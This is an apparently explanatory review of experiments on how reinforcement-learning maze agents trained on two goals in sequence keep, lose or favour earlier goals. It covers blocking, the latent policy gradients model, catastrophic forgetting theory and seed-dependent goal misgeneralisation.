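Inhibition implies that the order of the stages should matter when the goals share a feature. An agent that learns the red cross first should value crosses more than one that learns the red diamond first, because red already attracts the second agent by the time it meets a cross. Brown and Young tested this by comparing each sequence with its reverse. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it came in the second goal. Order had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

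The sample behind this result is small. Because no second goal was blue, a sequence has a reverse only if each of its goals is red or black. That gives 28 pairs of sequences. The two goals share a feature in 16 of these pairs and have none in common in the other 12. Only six pairs have goals of the same colour with exactly one cross, so the finding about crosses is based on about a dozen agents.

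When two goals were unrelated, agents valued each goal's features about equally whether they trained on that goal first or second. If later training overwrote earlier training, agents should have valued a goal's features much more when it came second. Which of two unrelated goals an agent prefers may therefore depend more on how easily it learns their colours and shapes than on which goal came last.

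A modest advantage for the later goal could still decide which goal the agent reaches when the two are otherwise closely matched. Suppose being trained second adds 50 Elo points to each of a goal's two features, and the goals are otherwise equally attractive. The later goal then leads by 100 points, and the agent should reach it first in about 64% of the episodes that end at one of the two.

Brown and Young also compared versions of their predictive model that used different information about training. They fitted each version to one-stage agents and used it to predict the choices of two-stage agents. The full model reduced the mismatch with the observed choices by 51%, relative to a baseline that gives every outcome the same probability. A version that used only the last stage reduced it by 30%, and one that used both goals but ignored their order reduced it by 47%.

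Knowing what the first goal was therefore improved the predictions a great deal, but knowing which goal came first added little. This agrees with the lack of a strong order effect for unrelated goals, which make up half of the sequences without distractors. But the comparison may understate the importance of order, because the model may not fully capture order effects, as Brown and Young acknowledge.

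### Blocking in animal learning

Psychologists know a similar effect from experiments on animals. If an animal has learnt that a light signals food, and a tone then starts to accompany the light, the animal learns little about the tone. Leon Kamin described this effect, called blocking, in the 1960s. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a model that explains it. They assumed that an animal learns from a reward only to the extent that the reward is unexpected. In simplified form, the model changes the strength $V_i$ of each cue that is present by

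$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength that the reward can support, $\alpha_i$ is the learning rate for cue $i$, and the sum runs over all cues present. When their combined strength reaches $\lambda$, the animal fully expects the reward and learning stops.

The rule applies to the maze objects if each colour and shape counts as a cue. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, every learning rate is 0.2, and the agent trains on a red diamond first. Red and diamond both start at 0, so the gap between $\lambda$ and their sum is 1, and each rises by 0.2. The gap is then 0.6, and each rises by another 0.12. This continues until red and diamond are both at 0.5.

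When the red cross becomes the goal, red is already at 0.5 and cross is at 0, so their sum is only 0.5 short of 1. Training raises each by 0.25, to 0.75 for red and 0.25 for cross. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, the gap would have been 1, and cross would have reached 0.5. The table shows the values at the end of training.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
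| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

This simple rule reproduces all four of Brown and Young's findings. Blue and diamond keep their value after training on the red cross. When both goals are red, red gains value and cross gains less than it otherwise would. Reversing the stages changes the values of diamond and cross when both goals are red, but changes no values when the goals are the blue diamond and the red cross. Brown and Young note that their model, latent policy gradients, strongly resembles Rescorla and Wagner's and also predicts blocking.

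However, the agreement on persistence is weak evidence because persistence is built into the rule. The rule never changes the strength of an absent cue, so blue and diamond cannot lose value while the agent trains on red crosses. In a neural network, they can lose value through interference. The agreement on inhibition and order is stronger evidence because the rule does not directly specify those effects.

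The rule also predicts that the agent should prefer the first goal when the two goals share a feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, the diamond's total is 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25, and the cross's is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The prediction holds even if the learning rates are unequal, because the gap left to fill when the second stage starts equals the value that the diamond shape has acquired. The cross shape shares that gap with red, so it always ends with less value than the diamond shape. If the goals have nothing in common, their totals are equal and the rule predicts no preference.

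Brown and Young give no average for this comparison. An average would help test the blocking explanation, because an agent that has forgotten part of its first goal could value every feature except the diamond shape as the rule predicts, and would then choose the cross.

### Possible causes in the network

Blocking describes how the values of features change but does not explain what happens inside the network. Brown and Young say their results are consistent with several known effects in neural networks, but they did not test any of these directly, for instance by measuring gradients or the activity of individual neurons. Their control agents still provide some evidence about which explanations are plausible.

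Gradient starvation is the closest match to blocking. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues used the term in 2021 for cases where easily learned features dominate a network's updates and suppress the learning of other useful ones. The critic could produce a similar effect in the mazes. If an agent already approaches red objects, its critic will soon predict a high return whenever a red cross is in view. Reaching the cross is then no better than expected, so PPO changes the policy very little and the cross shape gains little value. This explanation of inhibition is plausible, but nobody has tested it in these agents.

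Networks tend to become less able to adapt to new data as training goes on, a loss of plasticity that Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues studied in a 2024 paper. If this happened in the first stage, the second goal should gain less value than it would in a fresh network, whatever the first goal was. A general loss of plasticity cannot explain why the controls for inhibition learnt the new feature much better than the agents they were compared with, because the controls had also been through a first stage of 3 million moves. It might still weaken learning in both groups, but the reward recovered rapidly after most changes of goal, which suggests that the agents could still adapt.

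In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a primacy bias in reinforcement learning, in which early training data can have an outsized effect on what an agent learns. On its own, this bias would make a feature more valuable in the first goal than in the second, even when the goals are unrelated. Brown and Young found no strong difference of this kind. Forgetting might have offset the bias, but their results give no particular reason to think so.

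The first goal may persist without any of these causes. Second-stage reward alone cannot remove a mixed policy, so the agent would keep responding to blue diamonds unless updates for the red cross happened to disrupt that response. Training on a new task disrupted old skills in Nolle and colleagues' parking study, but the two maze stages share a navigation skill, which may be why more of the first goal survives.

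### Path dependence

Training is path-dependent if its result depends on the route taken as well as the final objective. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger wrote about path dependence in 2022. If training is path-dependent, two agents that do equally well in the same final stage may behave differently elsewhere because of what they learnt before. Without path dependence, developers could predict an agent's behaviour from the final stage alone, provided that it was long enough.

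Training may be path dependent because many different networks can solve the same task. Gradient-based training changes the weights only until the current loss is low, so it tends to stop at a solution near its starting point. In the earlier example with two weights, training on the loss $a^2$ brings $a$ to 0 and leaves $b$ wherever the first task put it, whether that was 1 or 3. Both networks then have zero loss on the second task, but they differ in how well they perform the first.

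Brown and Young conclude that the values of reinforcement learning agents are path-dependent. They have strong evidence that the first goal has a lasting effect, but weaker evidence that the order of the goals matters. Order had some effect when the goals shared a feature, so in such cases developers would need to know everything an agent had trained on and when.

Chance could also account for some of the differences between agents. All eight two-stage agents with a given first goal started as copies of the same one-stage agent, so the 96 agents come from only twelve runs of first-stage training. If one run produced an unusual preference for blue, all eight copies would start the second stage with it. Brown and Young argue that their many related sequences partly make up for the lack of repeated runs. That argument is reasonable for the averages, which combine several first goals, but the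 agents in the individual examples could be unusual.

An agent's own choices may also create path dependence. In an interview with the researcher Quintin Pope, the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) described shard theory as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Human habits suggest one way an early goal might persist. Someone who likes apples goes where there are apples, eats more of them and so strengthens the habit, unless a bad apple makes them ill. An agent that seeks out its first goal might likewise keep collecting the rewards that taught it to do so.

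This mechanism requires the first goal to remain available and rewarding. In Brown and Young's second stage it did not, so the persistence they observed must have another cause. A similar mechanism might contribute to strengthening, since an agent that favours red objects goes to the red cross and receives a reward for it. An early goal could matter more in a richer environment, where the agent chooses which rewards to pursue.

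### Faster learning of a second goal

A first goal can also help an agent learn the next one. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Manenti and Iannelli (2025) tested this with an agent that has a high-level policy, which picks a tile on a small map, and a low-level policy, which learns how to get there. The agent earns a reward from the environment when it moves onto a green tile. They trained the agent for 5,000 episodes with the green tile in one place, then moved the tile to a different room and trained the agent for 10,000 more.

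Manenti and Iannelli considered whether learning the first goal would give the low-level policy skills it could reuse, or bias the agent towards the old location and slow it down. The pretrained agent settled on a policy for the new location after about 6,816 episodes, about 21% fewer than the 8,620 or so needed by an agent trained on that location from scratch. It also earned more reward in the end, and its results varied less. Manenti and Iannelli think the low-level policy probably retained useful skills for reaching tiles.

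The first stage took more episodes than it later saved. The pretrained agent needed 11,816 episodes in total, including the original 5,000, so learning the first goal helps only if the agent needs that goal anyway or will learn several more. The two agents also explored differently. During retraining, the low-level policy always took its highest-rated action, and only the high-level policy explored. This may partly explain the difference in speed and the lower variation.

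The agent's design also favours reuse. It stores its estimates in tables, and the low-level table has separate entries for each target tile. Learning to reach a new tile therefore does not change its estimates for reaching the old one, whereas in Brown and Young's networks every update can affect both goals. The experiment also does not show whether the agent prefers the old location or the new one, because the map never had more than one green tile at a time.

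## The view that similarity between the goals decides

A third view holds that the outcome depends on how similarly the agent represents the two goals. Training on one object changes the value of every object that the network treats as related to it, so the second stage can make the first goal more or less attractive. For example, an agent that learnt by the Rescorla-Wagner rule would prefer its first goal if the two goals shared a feature, and would have no preference otherwise. Neither overwriting nor persistence alone predicts this pattern.

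Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, quantifies this idea. It simulates how a few feature values change, using a description of an agent's training, without running the network or the maze. Its predictions depend on how readily agents come to value each feature and how training on one feature affects the others.

### Salience

The salience of a feature, such as a colour or a shape, is how strongly it drives what an agent pursues in new situations. Brown and Young measured it in the one-stage agents trained without distractors, averaging each feature's Elo score over the agents whose goal had that feature. Shapes generally scored higher than colours. The cross scored highest and black scored lowest. The maze walls are also black, and agents trained on black objects mostly chose new objects by shape.

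The agents generally favoured shape over colour, but the one trained only on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the agents' convolutional neural networks, which scan a picture with small filters. They cite earlier work on image classifiers. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), researchers gave a trained classifier two labelled pictures, one that matched a third picture in shape and one that matched it in colour. The classifier gave the third picture the label of the shape match in 68% of cases on one set of pictures and 97% on another.

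Other results cast doubt on whether this bias is inherent to convolutional networks. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested classifiers on negatives, which are pictures with reversed brightness that keep their shapes but change their colours. Networks that did about equally well on ordinary pictures differed greatly on the negatives, so the bias must depend on details of design and training. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) suggests that earlier studies may have found a shape bias only because they compared shape with colour and left out texture. Brown and Young also cite *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) in support of a shape bias, but that paper describes colour as much simpler to detect than shape, because a network needs to find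 only one pixel of the right colour.

In Langosco and colleagues' maze, agents trained on a yellow line preferred the object that matched it in colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and found that changing only the random seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. Brown and Young's ranking of features therefore describes their own agents and mazes, and a different set-up could reverse it.

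### From feature values to choices

The model describes an object by ten possible features, four colours and six shapes. Each object has one colour and one shape, and its value is the sum of the values of the two. For an object $A$,

$$v_A = \phi_A \cdot S w$$

Here $\phi_A$ is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The list $w$ holds ten latent variables, which change during simulated training. The saliency matrix $S$ converts them into the ten feature values and stays fixed. Brown and Young tried other numbers of latent variables and found that the fit stopped improving at eight.

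When an agent faces objects $A$ and $B$, the model turns their values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives each option a share in proportion to the exponential of its value:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A} + e^{v_B} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, which always has a value of zero. These values are Elo scores rescaled so that one unit equals about 174 Elo points.

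### What one stage of training does in the model

In a training maze without distractors, the simulated agent either reaches the goal or reaches nothing. If the goal has value $v$, the probability of reaching it is $p = e^v/(1 + e^v)$. Training increases the quantity

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p \ln p - (1 - p)\ln(1 - p)$$

The first term is the chance of success, which stands in for the reward. The second is a temperature $\tau$ times the entropy of the choice, which measures its randomness. Without the entropy term, a higher $v$ would always be better, so $v$ would grow forever instead of stopping at a finite value. Brown and Young's fitted temperature is 0.698, so $J$ is about 0.98 when $v$ is 0, 1.15 when $v$ is 1.43 and 1.04 when $v$ is 4.

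The gradient of $J$ shows where this maximum lies. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1 + \tau \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which simplifies to $1 - \tau v$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $v$ is $p(1-p)$, and $v$ changes with the latent variables in the direction $S^T\phi$, where $S^T$ is $S$ with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the three gives

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\, p\,(1 - p)\, S^T \phi$$

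The first factor is positive while $v$ is below $1/\tau$ and negative above it. Training therefore pushes the goal's value towards a target of $1/\tau$, or about 1.43. At that value the simulated agent reaches a lone goal in about 81% of episodes. The target is the same for every object, so a fully trained red cross has the same value as a fully trained red diamond. Salience affects how the value divides between colour and shape.

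The direction $S^T\phi$ does not change during a stage, so the latent variables move along a straight line until the goal reaches its target. All the settings of $w$ that give the goal exactly this value form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The line meets the hyperplane at a right angle, so the stage takes $w$ to the nearest point on it. Mathematicians call this a projection:

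$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\|S^T\phi\|^2}\, S^T\phi$$

A second stage projects the result onto the second goal's hyperplane. The earlier goal affects the final point because the second projection starts where the first ended. If the first stage had ended somewhere else, the final point would be different, even though both final points give the second goal the same value.

Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value for the latent variables by reducing the difference between the simulated agents' choices and the real agents' choices. $S$ has 55 free entries, all on or above its diagonal, so they fitted 57 numbers in total. All 298 agents share these numbers, and agents in the model differ only in their training history.

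### The similarity matrix

Training on one object moves $w$ in the direction $S^T\phi_A$. The effect on another object's value depends on $\phi_B \cdot S S^T \phi_A$, so the matrix $SS^T$ contains everything needed to work out how value spreads. Brown and Young interpret it as a measure of similarity between features. These are its entries for two colours and two shapes:

| | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
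|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4.838 | −0.477 | 0.250 | −0.125 |
| Red | −0.477 | 4.516 | 0.352 | −0.414 |
| Diamond | 0.250 | 0.352 | 3.500 | −0.792 |
| Cross | −0.125 | −0.414 | −0.792 | 8.882 |

Each diagonal entry is a feature's learning rate. The cross has the highest, followed by the ring at 6.141 and the plus at 6.115. Black, at 1.585, has by far the lowest of the seven features that appeared in training goals. Brown and Young call black the weakest feature, although the hollow diamond, which was never a goal, is slightly lower at 1.449. Agents learn the diamond more slowly than blue or red, which fits the behaviour of the agent trained on the red diamond.

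The other entries show how training on one feature changes the value of another. Diamond and cross have a negative entry, so training on diamonds makes crosses less attractive. Similarity in this sense can differ from how similar the shapes look to people. A cross looks like a plus turned by 45 degrees, yet the entry for cross and plus is −1.025, while the entry for diamond and plus is 0.903.

The similarity of two objects is the sum of four entries, one for each pairing of a feature of the first with a feature of the second. For the blue diamond and the red cross, this gives −0.477 − 0.125 + 0.352 − 0.792 = −1.042. For the red diamond and the red cross, the shared colour contributes 4.516 to a total of 3.662. The similarity of an object to itself is 8.838 for the blue diamond, 8.720 for the red diamond and 12.570 for the red cross.

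When training raises the value of object $A$ by some amount, the value of object $B$ changes by that amount times the similarity of $A$ and $B$, divided by the similarity of $A$ to itself. If every feature had a learning rate of 1 and did not affect the other features, this calculation would give the same values as the Rescorla–Wagner rule with equal learning rates.

### Two sequences worked through

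The published matrix can be used to calculate which of its two goals a simulated agent should choose. The results below come from applying Brown and Young's formula with a temperature of 0.698, latent variables that start at zero, and training that continues until each goal reaches its target of 1.43. Brown and Young do not give these results themselves.

Suppose the first goal is a blue diamond. The first stage raises the blue diamond from 0 to 1.43 and changes the red cross by 1.43 × (−1.042/8.838), or about −0.17. The second stage then has to raise the red cross by 1.60, to 1.43. This changes the blue diamond by 1.60 × (−1.042/12.570), or about −0.13, which leaves it at 1.30. The exponentials of 1.30 and 1.43 are about 3.67 and 4.19, and adding 1 for the outcome of reaching neither object gives a total of 8.86. The agent therefore reaches the blue diamond first in about 41% of episodes,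 the red cross first in 47% and neither in 11%.

If the first goal is a red diamond instead, the first stage also raises the red cross, to 0.60. The second stage then adds only the remaining 0.83 to the red cross. Because the objects are similar, this also raises the red diamond by a further 0.24, to 1.67.

| | Blue diamond, then red cross | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Second goal's value after the first stage | −0.17 | 0.60 |
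| First goal's final value | 1.30 | 1.67 |
| Second goal's final value | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| First goal reached first | 41% | 51% |
| Second goal reached first | 47% | 40% |
| Neither reached | 11% | 9% |

In the second sequence, the agent keeps the earlier goal although all the recent training was on the later one. Training on the red cross increases the value of red, which also raises the value of the red diamond. The diamond shape loses very little of the value it gained in the first stage, so the red diamond's value rises above the target at which its own training stopped.

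The separate feature values also show inhibition. The cross shape's value ends at 0.93 when the first goal was the blue diamond, but at only 0.36 when it was the red diamond.

These examples simplify the fitted model slightly. Brown and Young's latent variables start at −0.372, representing a mild reluctance to pursue anything before training. Starting there gives about 38%, 50% and 12% for the first sequence and 55%, 36% and 9% for the second, so the same goal has the largest share in each sequence. The simulation also takes 100 small steps in each stage, which Brown and Young only approximate as full convergence.

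The predicted leads are small in either case. In the simplified version, the red diamond leads the red cross by about 42 Elo points and the blue diamond trails it by about 23. Chance could easily reverse the smaller lead in a single agent's 100 episodes on the relevant pair.

### When the earlier goal should win

Both examples follow a general rule. Let $K_{12}$ be the similarity of the two goals, $K_{22}$ the similarity of the second goal to itself, and $u$ the second goal's value when the second stage begins. After that stage, the first goal leads the second by

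$$v_1 - v_2 = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - u\right)\frac{K_{12}}{K_{22}}$$

The first goal starts the second stage at the target $1/\tau$. The second stage raises the second goal by $1/\tau - u$, which brings it to the same target. The fraction is the share of this rise that passes to the first goal. Because the second goal ends at the target, the first goal's gain above the target is its lead.

If the first stage leaves the second goal below its target, positive similarity therefore favours the first goal and negative similarity favours the second. If the first stage raises the second goal exactly to its target, the second stage changes nothing and the goals tie. If the first stage raises the second goal above its target, the second stage lowers both goals and the second goal wins. Brown and Young do not report this rule as a finding or compare it with the agents' direct choices between their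 two goals.

When the latent variables start at zero, the proviso never matters for two different training objects in the published matrix, because no first goal raises another object all the way to the target. The rule then predicts that the first goal will win in all 40 sequences where the goals share exactly one feature, because their similarity is always positive. In the 48 sequences without a shared feature, the similarity is positive in 24 and negative in 24, and some of the predicted leads are tiny. That even split agrees with Brown and Young's observation that order had no strong effect for unrelated goals.

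The lead does not always grow with similarity. A second goal that is very similar to the first already has most of its value when the second stage begins, so little further training can spill over to the first. When the values start at zero, the lead is largest if the first stage brings the second goal halfway to its target. Training on the red diamond brings the red cross 42% of the way, so the red diamond's lead is close to the maximum for goals with these learning rates.

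The rule also implies that when the goals are similar, their training order matters more than which objects they are. If the agent trains on the red cross first and the red diamond second, the cross ends at 1.86 and the diamond at 1.43. The agent should then reach the cross first in about 55% of episodes and the diamond first in about 36%. If the training order is reversed, the agent should reach the diamond first more often. An experimenter who trained only one of these orders might attribute the result to the object instead of the order.

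### Similarity in studies of forgetting

The same mathematics appears in research on forgetting. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The models had more weights than they needed, so many settings of the weights could solve any one task. Training on a task until the error vanished moved the weights to the solution nearest to their values before that training, as in latent policy gradients. If each task is a single equation, this is the Kaczmarz method, which solves a system of equations by satisfying them one at a time. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that learning a whole task this way is equivalent to a single step of gradient descent on a modified objective.

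Evron and colleagues described the similarity of two tasks by the angles between the sets of inputs they use. They proved that learning a second task leaves the first intact, whatever the correct answers are, only if every such angle is 0 or 90 degrees. With a single angle $\theta$, the worst possible forgetting after each task has had one turn is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cos^2\theta\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

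The average squared error over the two tasks peaks at 0.125 when the tasks are 45 degrees apart and is only about 0.015 at 10 or 80 degrees, on a scale where the inputs and the ideal weights have a size of at most 1. Tasks in between interfere with each other most, because nearly identical tasks have almost the same solutions and unrelated tasks use different weights.

The maze model has the same pattern, but with a different meaning. In regression, a prediction above its correct value is as wrong as one below it, so both count as forgetting. But a first goal that ends above its target in the maze model is more attractive than before. The red diamond beats the red cross because of this disturbance, which Evron and colleagues would count as forgetting. Their result therefore supports the claim that similarity determines how much the second stage changes the first goal, but the sign of the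 similarity determines which goal benefits.

They also found that the most harmful angle depends on how many times the tasks are repeated. After five rounds of alternation between two tasks, the most harmful angle is about 18 degrees, because training on one of two nearly aligned tasks corrects the errors left by the other very slowly. In the maze model, endless alternation between the red diamond and the red cross would bring both to 1.43, and the preference would disappear. No experiment has checked this, because Brown and Young's agents were trained in at most two stages.

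Evidence from deep networks supports the same conclusion. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), researchers built a series of second tasks by mixing data from the first task with data from a dissimilar one. The network forgot the first task most when the mixture was intermediate. Other theorists have concluded that greater similarity causes more forgetting, but Evron and colleagues attribute that conclusion to a loose upper bound.

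Tasks can also be similar in more than one respect. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) distinguishes the features a network extracts from its input from the read-out, the step that turns those features into an answer. Counting blue squares and counting red circles require different features but could use the same read-out. The maze stages resemble this case, since the agent has to recognise a different object in each stage but do the same thing with it.

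Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, analysed a linear model and found that the worst case is two tasks with similar features but different read-outs, which badly impairs both transfer of knowledge to the new task and retention of the old one. In a maze, an agent would face this case if it had to approach red diamonds in one stage and avoid them in the next. Switching the goal from a red diamond to a red cross without distractors never requires this reversal, which may help explain why the first goal's value survives so well. This explanation is an inference from a much simpler model.

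Graham found no independent effect of similarity, but this is only weak evidence against the view. Graham ran a hundred trials with agents that stored their estimates in tables and so could not spread value to an unfamiliar object through shared weights. The amount of forgetting also varied widely between trials, and the tasks did not cover the range of similarity evenly, so Graham could have missed a moderate effect.

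### How much history and order matter

Besides the versions that use only the last stage or ignore the order of the goals, Brown and Young tested two others. Both use a diagonal saliency matrix, which removes all links between different features, but the second also allows combinations of features, such as red with diamond, to have values of their own.

The table gives the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, measured by KL divergence (lower is better). For the first column, Brown and Young fitted and tested each version on all the agents. For the second, they tested each version on agents they had left out of the fitting. The last two columns are harder tests, in which they fitted each version to a simpler kind of training and used it to predict the results of a more complex kind.

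| Version | All agents | Agents left out | One stage to two stages | No distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Order ignored | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Feature combinations | 0.1605 | 0.1637 | 0.2009 | 0.1653 |
| No links between features | 0.1765 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 | 0.1762 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
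| Uniform guessing | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

The version that uses only the last stage represents the case where the later goal completely overwrites the earlier one. On all agents, it achieves about 76% of the full model's improvement over uniform guessing, so the most recent goal is a good first guess at what an agent will pursue. The remaining 24% or so probably understates how much the earlier goal adds, because the comparison includes one-stage agents, which have no earlier goal. The gap is wider in the third column, where every predicted agent had two stages.

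Order contributes much less. Across all agents, the version of the model that ignores order achieves about 99% of the full model's improvement. For agents left out of the fitting, the two versions' scores differ by 0.0022, less than the standard error of either score (about 0.003). Both versions were scored on the same agents, so the difference may be more reliable than these errors imply, but it is still small.

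Links between features improve the overall fit more than order does. Without the links, the loss rises from 0.1513 to 0.1765. This supports the similarity view, but much of the gain may come from predicting how agents treat objects they never trained on, which requires the links even for an agent trained in one stage.

Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's choices, without using its training history. These fits set lower bounds on the loss of 0.1247 with feature values and 0.0921 with object values. The feature values required 2,980 numbers. The full model uses 57 and achieves about 89% of the improvement that any method with additive feature values could achieve. The rest must come from something that the training history, as this model uses it, does not capture.

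The full model correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.71% of cases when all three outcomes were included and near-ties were left out. When Brown and Young removed the episodes that ended at neither object and rescaled the rest, its accuracy fell to 79.03%, compared with 71.69% for the last-stage version. Part of the full model's accuracy in predicting all three outcomes therefore comes from predicting how often an agent reaches either object.

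None of these scores directly tests the rule for choosing between the first and second goals. That choice is only one of 276 pairs for each two-stage agent, so a model could get it wrong every time with little effect on its average loss. For the same reason, the small contribution of order to these scores is limited evidence about that choice. If both goals were fully trained, a version of the model without order would give them the same target value and predict a tie, while the full model predicts a lead for the red diamond. This difference would barely change the average loss.

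### A model without general forgetting

Persistence is partly built into the full model, so the model's strong results are weaker evidence for persistence than they seem. In a stage without distractors, the latent variables move only in the direction set by the current goal, so a feature of the first goal can lose value only if it has a negative similarity to the second goal. The model has no general decay, in which an agent gradually loses whatever it does not practise. Adding a distractor gives the update a second direction but does not introduce decay.

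This limits how much forgetting the model can produce. When the latent variables start at zero, the largest fall for a first goal in any of the 96 sequences occurs when the agent trains on a blue cross and then a red ring. The blue cross drops from 1.43 to 1.15, so the agent would reach a lone blue cross in about 76% of episodes, down from 81%. If the latent variables start at their fitted values, it would do so in about 68%. The model produces nothing like PPO's collapse in Nolle and colleagues' parking study.

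In the last-stage version, the agent loses everything from the first stage, while in the full model it loses nothing except through negative similarity. The full model predicts better, so complete erasure is the worse assumption of the two. But the comparison doesn't test partial loss, and a model in which the agent loses a quarter or a half of its earlier values might fit the data better still.

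Even moderate decay could change which goal wins. Suppose an agent trained on the red diamond loses a fixed share of every feature value before it starts on the red cross. In the simplified calculation, a loss of about 19% removes the red diamond's lead, and any greater loss makes the red cross win. Brown and Young could check for decay by adding a decay rate to the model and fitting it to the two-stage agents, or by counting how often those agents chose their first goal over their second.

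## The view that chance and local reflexes decide

An agent's training history may not settle which goal it goes to, though the other three views all assume it does. Two agents with the same history can differ because their networks started from different random weights. An agent that seems to pursue a goal may also just be responding to whatever is near it. In either case, "the goal it kept" would describe a chance result of one training run or a set of habits. The leads in the two worked examples were only 42 and 23 Elo points, so small influences of this kind could decide the outcome.

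### The line and the gem

Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and they reported that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several random seeds. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, which here sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Changing the seed repeats the training with different weights and mazes.

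In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek re-examined the test and found that the program shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the red line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent cannot choose a line it cannot see, so the gem's 89% share is weak evidence that the agent favoured colour over shape. The red line also had a few yellow pixels on it.

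To remove these differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used only 5 by 5 mazes. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

### The same training with different seeds

They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, although several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most of the agents navigated competently, so the seed had changed what they pursued without making them less capable.

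Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the disagreement to colour channels. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is strong in the red and green channels and absent from the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line through either red or green, and training rewards both methods equally. An agent that relies on the red channel gets little signal from a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel goes to the line, because in that channel a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, while the gem has the wrong shape.

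To test this explanation, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The colour channel an agent relied on therefore seems to explain much of its apparent preference for colour over shape.

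Another result does not fit the explanation. A red line on a black background is visible in only one channel, so the researchers expected no goal misgeneralisation from agents trained on it. But when they offered 100 such agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

The consistency that Langosco and colleagues reported may still be real for their own test, since agents from most seeds also favoured the gem over the red line in the simpler mazes. But the results with the green line show that agents can agree on one pair of objects and disagree on another, so testing a few seeds on one pair can't establish that a kind of training leads to a particular goal.

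### Rare exceptions and accidental contact

Some agents behaved in ways that almost no others did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in a single channel.

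If a particular oddity occurs in one run out of 500, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of 298 independently trained agents has it. An oddity would matter most in one of the twelve one-stage agents that Brown and Young copied for the second stage.

An agent may also reach an object without pursuing it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in the maze with a yellow line and found that agents stepped on it about 20% of the time on their way to the line. They therefore treated a rate of 80% as a complete preference.

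Brown and Young report no such baseline, but the size of their mazes allows a rough estimate. The average distance between two random cells in an 8 by 8 grid is a little over five moves, so an agent crosses four or five other cells on its way to an object. With about 50 open cells, the agent has roughly a 9% chance of stepping on a second object by accident. An agent that pursued only the first object would reach it first in about 91% of episodes, a lead of about 400 Elo points. Accidental contact therefore makes strong preferences look weaker, but it should not favour either goal, because both appear in random places.

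### One run per training sequence

Brown and Young acknowledge using only one seed per agent, but argue that symmetries among their many training sequences serve a similar role to repeated runs.

The clearest symmetry is between red and blue. Swapping the two throughout a training sequence should change the result only by chance. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a black cross can therefore serve as a repeat of one trained on a blue diamond and then a black cross. No second goal was blue, so only sequences that end with a black goal can have such a counterpart. There are 16 such pairs, which cover 32 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors.

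Brown and Young's fitted similarity matrix allows a partial check of the symmetry between red and blue, since their matching entries should be equal. Their learning rates differ by only about 7%. Training on the cross lowers the value of red more than that of blue, but the difference is small compared with the cross's own learning rate. It could come from luck, the fitting procedure or the fact that blue was never the second goal. The symmetry seems to hold approximately in the averages.

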